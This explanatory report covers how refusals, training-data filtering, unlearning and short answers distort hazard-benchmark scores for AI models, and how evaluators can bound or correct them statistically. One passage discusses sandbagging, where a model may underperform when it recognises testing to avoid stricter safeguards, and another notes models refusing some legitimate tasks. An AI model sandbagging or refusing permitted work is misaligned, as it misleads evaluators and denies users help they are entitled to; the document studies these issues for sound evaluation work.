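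Unlearning tries to remove or suppress knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one such method, Circuit Breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text. The two lowered hazard scores by similar amounts. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking but left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on text about the hazardous topics themselves. When a test supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well and the models with Circuit Breaking did not.

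Unlearning can mislead evaluators who rely on helpful-only variants. If a developer makes the variant by retraining a model that has undergone unlearning, the retraining may also restore the unlearned knowledge. The variant then scores much higher than the production model, just as it would if refusals alone had lowered the production model's score. The production model's replies help evaluators tell the two causes apart, since unlearning leads to wrong answers and refusal training leads to declined questions.

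Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect. Anthropic worries that a model could selectively do badly when it recognises pre-release testing, perhaps to avoid stricter safeguards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi raises this possibility for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose results on OpenAI's High-level biological tests fell slightly while the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. He adds that his concern comes more from a general worry about sandbagging than from the scores.

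Evaluators can't assume whether recognising a test will raise or lower a model's hazard score. In one transcript from the DNA-screening task, the helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos 5 noted that it seemed to be in an evaluation and gave that as part of its reason for helping. In a separate experiment on general behaviour, Anthropic suppressed internal activity linked to one form of test awareness, and cooperation with misuse increased, although help with weapons stayed rare.

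Short answers are a more ordinary explanation for a lower score, and they lost Mythos 5 points on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks. Anthropic does not consider the drop a real loss of ability. Refusal is an unlikely cause because the score came from a helpful-only snapshot. SecureBio's specialists found that the GPT-5.5 checkpoints often explained things more briefly than GPT-5.4, which could lower their scores wherever a grader rewards detail.

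The table shows what each cause predicts, with "low" meaning lower than general capability would suggest.

| Cause | Production model | Helpful-only variant | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Low, with many refusals | Not low | Score rises when refusals stop |
| Filtered training data | Low, with wrong answers | Low | Rises if the test supplies the missing text, but not after a little further training |
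| Unlearning | Low, with wrong answers | Low, unless retraining restored the knowledge | Rises quickly with further training |
| Deliberate underperformance | Low, with few open refusals | Could be either | Score changes when the task looks less like a test |
| Short answers | Slightly low | Slightly low | Rises when the prompt asks for every step |

A developer may also combine data filtering with refusal training. The helpful-only variant will then recover part of the gap, and the rest will be due to missing knowledge.

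### Refusals as missing data

When a model refuses a benchmark question, evaluators can't see whether it would have been right. Statisticians have long dealt with a similar missing-data problem when people leave survey questions blank.

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin set out the distinction that most later work uses. Data are missing at random if the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself, once the analyst accounts for the observed data. If the chance still depends on the value, the data are missing not at random. "Missing at random" is a misleading name, because it can apply to a model that refuses every second virology question and no chemistry questions. It applies if, within virology, the model is no more likely to refuse questions it would have got right than questions it would have got wrong.

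When this condition holds, the evaluator can correct the score by computing accuracy on the answered questions in each topic, then weighting each topic by its share of the whole test. In the earlier example, the test has 60 sensitive questions and 40 mild ones, the model refuses 80% of the sensitive ones, and the simple refusal-corrected score is 63.1%. Of the questions it answers, the model gets 40% of the sensitive ones and 70% of the mild ones right. The weighted score is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52%, which is the true score.

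Now suppose that within the sensitive group the model mostly refuses the questions it knows best, and gets only 25% of the remaining ones right. The same calculation gives 43%, although the true score is still 52%. Evaluators could not detect this error from the model's answers, because the evidence for it is in the questions the model refused.

Which assumption is reasonable depends partly on whether a classifier or the model itself refuses. If a classifier reacts to words in the question before the model starts work, the refusal can't depend on the model's answer, and the evaluator can see the same words and adjust for them. The problem is worse when the model reasons first and refuses after finding a dangerous answer, because success then leads to refusal.

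SecureBio's conversations with the GPT-5.5 checkpoints provide some evidence of selective refusal. Its specialists found that the models generally discussed ideas but withheld practical detail. On a test that mixes conceptual and practical questions, the answered questions would therefore be disproportionately conceptual. An evaluator could allow for this by labelling each question as one kind or the other and weighting the answered ones to match the full test's mix, but only if the model answers at least some of the practical questions.

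### How wide the uncertainty is

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume anything about the refused questions can calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as worst-case bounds, for surveys and policy studies with missing outcomes. If a model refuses a share R of the questions and gets a share C of the others right, then:

Lowest possible score = (1 − R)C

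Highest possible score = (1 − R)C + R

OpenAI obtains the same limits by counting refusals first as failures and then as successes. The limits are always R apart, however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

SecureBio's HPCT results for high-concern pathogens are an example of this. Suppose that Claude Opus 4 refused exactly 90% of the questions and got 70% of the rest right, and that GPT-5.4, which refused 35%, got 66% of the rest right.

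| Model | Refused | Right, of those answered | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 90% | 70% | 7.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 66% | 42.9% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 0.1% | 64.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% |

The Opus 4 score is consistent with almost any level of knowledge. The GPT-5.4 score is more useful, but the model could still be anywhere from 13 points better to 22 points worse than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Without further assumptions, evaluators can't tell whether OpenAI's newer model had more of the tested knowledge.

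The uncertainty grows when both generations refuse. The lowest possible change is the new model's lowest possible score minus the old model's highest, and the highest possible change is the new model's highest minus the old model's lowest, so the width of the range is the sum of the two refusal rates. If the newer model also refused 35% and got 70% of the rest right, its score would lie between 45.5% and 80.5%, and the change from GPT-5.4 would lie between −32.4 and +37.6 points.

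Bounds this wide are often useless, but they do show how much of a published comparison rests on assumptions. An evaluator can then add assumptions one at a time. If experts reviewed the questions GPT-5.4 refused and judged that it would have got between 40% and 80% of them right, the range would narrow from 35 points to 14, from 56.9% to 70.9%. It would still include the GPT-5.5 checkpoint's score, so the order of the two models would remain unknown even under this fairly strong assumption.

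Repeated runs can narrow the bounds with a much weaker assumption. If a model refuses a question 90% of the time, asking it 32 times gives a 97% chance of at least one answer, compared with 65% for ten attempts. If refusing on a given run is unrelated to whether the model would have been right, these few answers give an unbiased, though noisy, estimate for the question. Only the questions that the model refuses every time are then missing. Suppose the average refusal rate is 35%, a fifth of the questions never get an answer, and the model refuses the others about 19% of the time. The range then shrinks from 35 points to 20.

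### The same weights with fewer refusals

A recent OpenAI release offers an unusual chance to see how a model would have answered some of the questions it refused. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that it supplies only to approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data or further tuning. OpenAI changed what the model will answer and who can use it.

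GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 have identical weights, but on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra refused 29.2% of the time and Rosalind refused 9.4%. OpenAI asks each question 32 times and scores the most common response. With refusals counted as wrong, Astra scored 63.3% and Rosalind scored 78.3%. An analyst who took the two for successive generations would mistake this 15-point difference for a gain in hazardous knowledge.

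GPT-6 Astra's true score lies between 63.3% and 90.0%, and GPT-Rosalind-6's lies between 78.3% and 85.0%. As expected, the second range fits inside the first and is about a quarter as wide.

The results also give a rough idea of how hard the refused questions were. GPT-6 Astra got 38 of its 44 answers right, and judging from its scores, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 47 of 56 right. If GPT-Rosalind-6 also got 38 of those 44 right, it got 9 of the 12 additional questions right, or 75%, compared with 86% on the 44. The refused questions may have been slightly harder, but 12 questions are far too few to be sure. GPT-6 Astra's refusal-corrected result of 86.4% is above GPT-Rosalind-6's upper limit, but by less than one question.

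### Modelling the refusals

Economists use selection models when the missing answers probably differ from the rest. The version associated with James Heckman has two linked equations. Adapted to refusals, one predicts whether the model answers a question and the other predicts whether it would be right:

The model answers if: A + u > 0

The model would be right if: B + v > 0

A and B depend on things the evaluator can measure, such as topic and format, while u and v stand for everything else. If u and v are uncorrelated, the refusals are missing at random. A positive correlation means the model tends to answer the questions it would get right, so the refusal-corrected result is too high. A negative correlation makes it too low.

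The evaluator never observes v for the refused questions. The standard model assumes that u and v are jointly normal, and without more information the estimate can depend heavily on that assumption. A much better basis for the estimate is a factor that affects refusals (A) but not ability (B). The settings that distinguish GPT-Rosalind-6 from GPT-6 Astra are a good candidate, as is a classifier that the developer can switch off. Different agent software would be a poor choice because it can also change how well the model works.

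Even then, the evidence covers only the questions that a model stops refusing under the looser setting. GPT-Rosalind-6's results provide no direct evidence about the four questions for which refusal was still its most common response.

Item-response models take a different approach, which test designers developed for exams. They estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, with θ for a model's ability, b for a question's difficulty and a for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

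Chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy (b = 0) and half are hard (b = 2), with a = 1 throughout. An AI model with ability θ = 1 gets 73% of the easy questions right and 27% of the hard ones, for a true score of 50%. If it refuses all the hard questions, its refusal-corrected result is 73%, based only on the easy questions. An item-response model can estimate the difficulty of the hard questions from other AI models' answers, estimate this model's θ as 1 from the easy questions alone, and predict that it would get 27% of the hard questions right.

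Analysts can handle refused questions in such a model in two main ways. The simpler way is to leave them out and estimate ability from the rest, which assumes that the missing answers are missing at random after accounting for each question's difficulty. The other is to add a second trait, the tendency to answer, and let it correlate with ability across AI models. This avoids the first assumption but requires assuming that a single tendency explains which AI models refuse which questions.

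Both also assume that a question is equally difficult, relative to the rest of the test, for every model. Data filtering would break this assumption, because a filtered model is much worse at hazardous questions than its general ability implies. If that model also refused the hazardous questions, an item-response model fitted to its other answers would predict success on them despite the lost knowledge. And if all the strongest models refuse the same questions, the difficulty estimates for those questions come entirely from weaker models.

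### Why one refusal rate is not enough

Using each model's overall refusal rate on a safety benchmark to adjust its hazard score would make sense if models differed only in how strict they were overall. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 81 models in HELM Safety, a collection of safety benchmarks from Stanford University.

Four of HELM Safety's five datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to decline harmful requests. On three of those four, nearly every model passed nearly every item, which left too little variation to study. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%. It contains direct harmful requests, harmful requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

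Stewart and colleagues fitted item-response models to four-fifths of the results and tested how well each model predicted the rest, using five random splits. They measured error by log-loss, where lower is better. The best model with a single refusal trait had a log-loss of 0.322. A model with separate traits for direct, contextual and copyright requests reached 0.258, and one with a trait for each of seven kinds of harm reached 0.255. The data therefore don't support a single trait, but they don't show how many there are.

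The copyright items explain much of this. Reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model has memorised it, which has little to do with caution. Scores for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, so models that refuse one kind usually refuse the other. But when the team removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one in all five splits (average error 0.278 versus 0.293).

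The audit also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. Among models with similar overall refusal scores, the two companies' models differed on 13 of the 398 items. When the team instead matched models on separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one item still differed. Two models with the same overall refusal rate can therefore refuse different things, and some of the apparent difference between developers comes from combining different kinds of requests into one score.

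These results are limited because many of the 81 models are close relatives, two AI judges supplied the scores, and HarmBench measures whether models comply with harmful requests rather than what they know. Outside copyright, scores for different kinds of harm were often fairly well correlated, at about 0.65 to 0.85. An overall refusal rate is therefore a reasonable warning sign that a hazard score may be unreliable, but a poor basis for correcting the score numerically.

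Correcting a hazard score with a model's overall refusal rate can give a badly wrong result. Suppose a model refuses 30% of all requests but 60% of the questions on a biology hazard test, and scores 24% on that test when refusals count as wrong. Dividing by 0.7, the share of requests it answers overall, gives 34%. Dividing by 0.4, the share of test questions it answers, gives 60%. Even with the test's own refusal rate, an evaluator can't tell whether the refused questions were easy or hard, so they need a refusal rate for every question.

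### Testing every generation twice

Statistical corrections try to recover information that a better experiment would have collected. The stronger design is to test each generation both as a production model and as a helpful-only variant, using the same procedure throughout. Suppose that two releases give these results:

| Version | Older release | Newer release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 50% | 60% | +10 |
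| Production | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| Hidden by safeguards | 10 points | 30 points | +20 |

The helpful-only row shows that ability rose, and the production row shows that ordinary users get less hazardous help than before. The last row shows how both can be true. Removing refusals can damage a model or leave some reluctance, so the evaluator should also run both versions on tasks that neither refuses and check that the scores agree.

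AISI's Zero Energy test comes close to this design for cybersecurity, although it covers only the versions without cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and GPT-6.2 Astra always did. Engadget reports that GPT-6 Astra, the generation between them, solved it in every run it finished. Differences in cyber safeguards can't explain this progression. The success rates are a poor measure of the gap between the two newest models, since both are near the maximum, but GPT-6 Astra took longer and cost more than GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI treats all the results as minimum estimates of ability.

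To use the same procedure, evaluators have to keep more than the questions the same. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), from a group of biological evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, lists system prompts, reasoning settings, agent software, tools, safeguards and scoring among the things that can change a result even when the model stays the same. It gives the example of running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort, a setting that evaluators don't always report.

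Such details can change scores by as much as the differences between generations. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2% on the day it launched GPT-Rosalind-6. SecureBio had run GPT-6 Astra with web search on, while the comparison models had run without it.

Evaluators can also add harmless questions that need the same skills and are about as difficult as the hazardous ones. If a new release does worse only on the hazardous questions, something specific to hazardous content has changed, and the main possible causes are refusal, filtering and unlearning. The helpful-only variant can help separate these. If the release does worse on both sets, shorter answers or a software fault are more likely causes. Anthropic, for instance, found that a few failed tool calls had slightly affected its earlier biological scores for Opus 4.8.

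*Deep Ignorance* used a simple form of this check. The team separated MMLU's high school and college biology questions from 53 subjects outside biology, so they could see whether filtering had also harmed ordinary biological knowledge. These controls were not matched for difficulty question by question. An evaluator could start from BioTIER's harmless prompts to get a closer match, but would need to add a way to grade the answers, because SecureBio wrote the prompts to test whether models answer.

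To match the difficulty of the hazardous and harmless question sets, evaluators need results from models that answer both freely. Helpful-only variants would be best, and older models with few refusals are a possible substitute. Evaluators also need to measure how often models refuse the harmless questions. In Wintermute's benchmark, even the most permissive combination of model and agent software refused 7% of the legitimate tasks.

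An evaluator who has a refusal rate for each question can also compare two production models on only the questions that both answer. This keeps the comparison fair when one model skips the hard questions. However, the result applies only to the questions compared, which may be the least dangerous on the test.

### What stands in the way

Getting helpful-only variants from developers is much harder than paying for the runs, at least for a single test. By Engadget's figures, a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so a dozen runs would cost roughly $2,000. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not settle what that means in practice.

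Once a developer withdraws an older model, outsiders can't run a new test on it or repeat an old test with updated software. The developer can, if it has kept the weights and the helpful-only variant. Otherwise, the best remedy is to run each new test on the outgoing model before it is withdrawn and keep its full answers, so that later evaluators can at least grade them again. Models with downloadable weights largely avoid this problem.

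Publishing the results carries risks too. An attacker who sees a large gap between the helpful-only and production scores learns that the model is worth stealing or that its safeguards are worth breaking. Results for each question could show which dangerous tasks the model does well. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to specify the configuration they tested and report uncertainty, but to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

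Evaluators can usually publish the total scores and refusal rates needed for a comparison, because these reveal much less than prompts or answers. An outside auditor could privately check the results for individual questions. SecureBio already reports only summary statistics, partly so that developers can't train their models to do well on particular tasks.

### What evaluators disclose

The AEF-1 standard, from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers much of the information that a reader would need. SecureBio, which helped to develop it, lists what it discloses in order to comply:

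- the model configurations it could use, the dates of its access, and how any shortage of access might affect its judgment of risk
- the evaluations it ran, with their agent software, tools and other settings, and the results
- its funding and any other conflicts of interest
- whether anything it has redacted makes a material difference to the conclusions

Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove results for being unfavourable. The list doesn't specifically mention refusal rates or the rule for scoring refusals. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gives both for several tests, so the gap may be more in the list than in SecureBio's practice. An explicit requirement to report them would still help readers compare reports from different evaluators.

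Reports on new models also need a standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that covers what chemical and biological tests measure, how evaluators run them and how the results inform decisions.

NTI's working group plans a shared reporting template and intends to identify which settings must stay the same for a comparison to be valid. It also says that a low score helps rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to that ability and the evaluator made an adequate effort to elicit it. A test in which a production model refused most of the questions does not meet these conditions, however fully the evaluator documents it.
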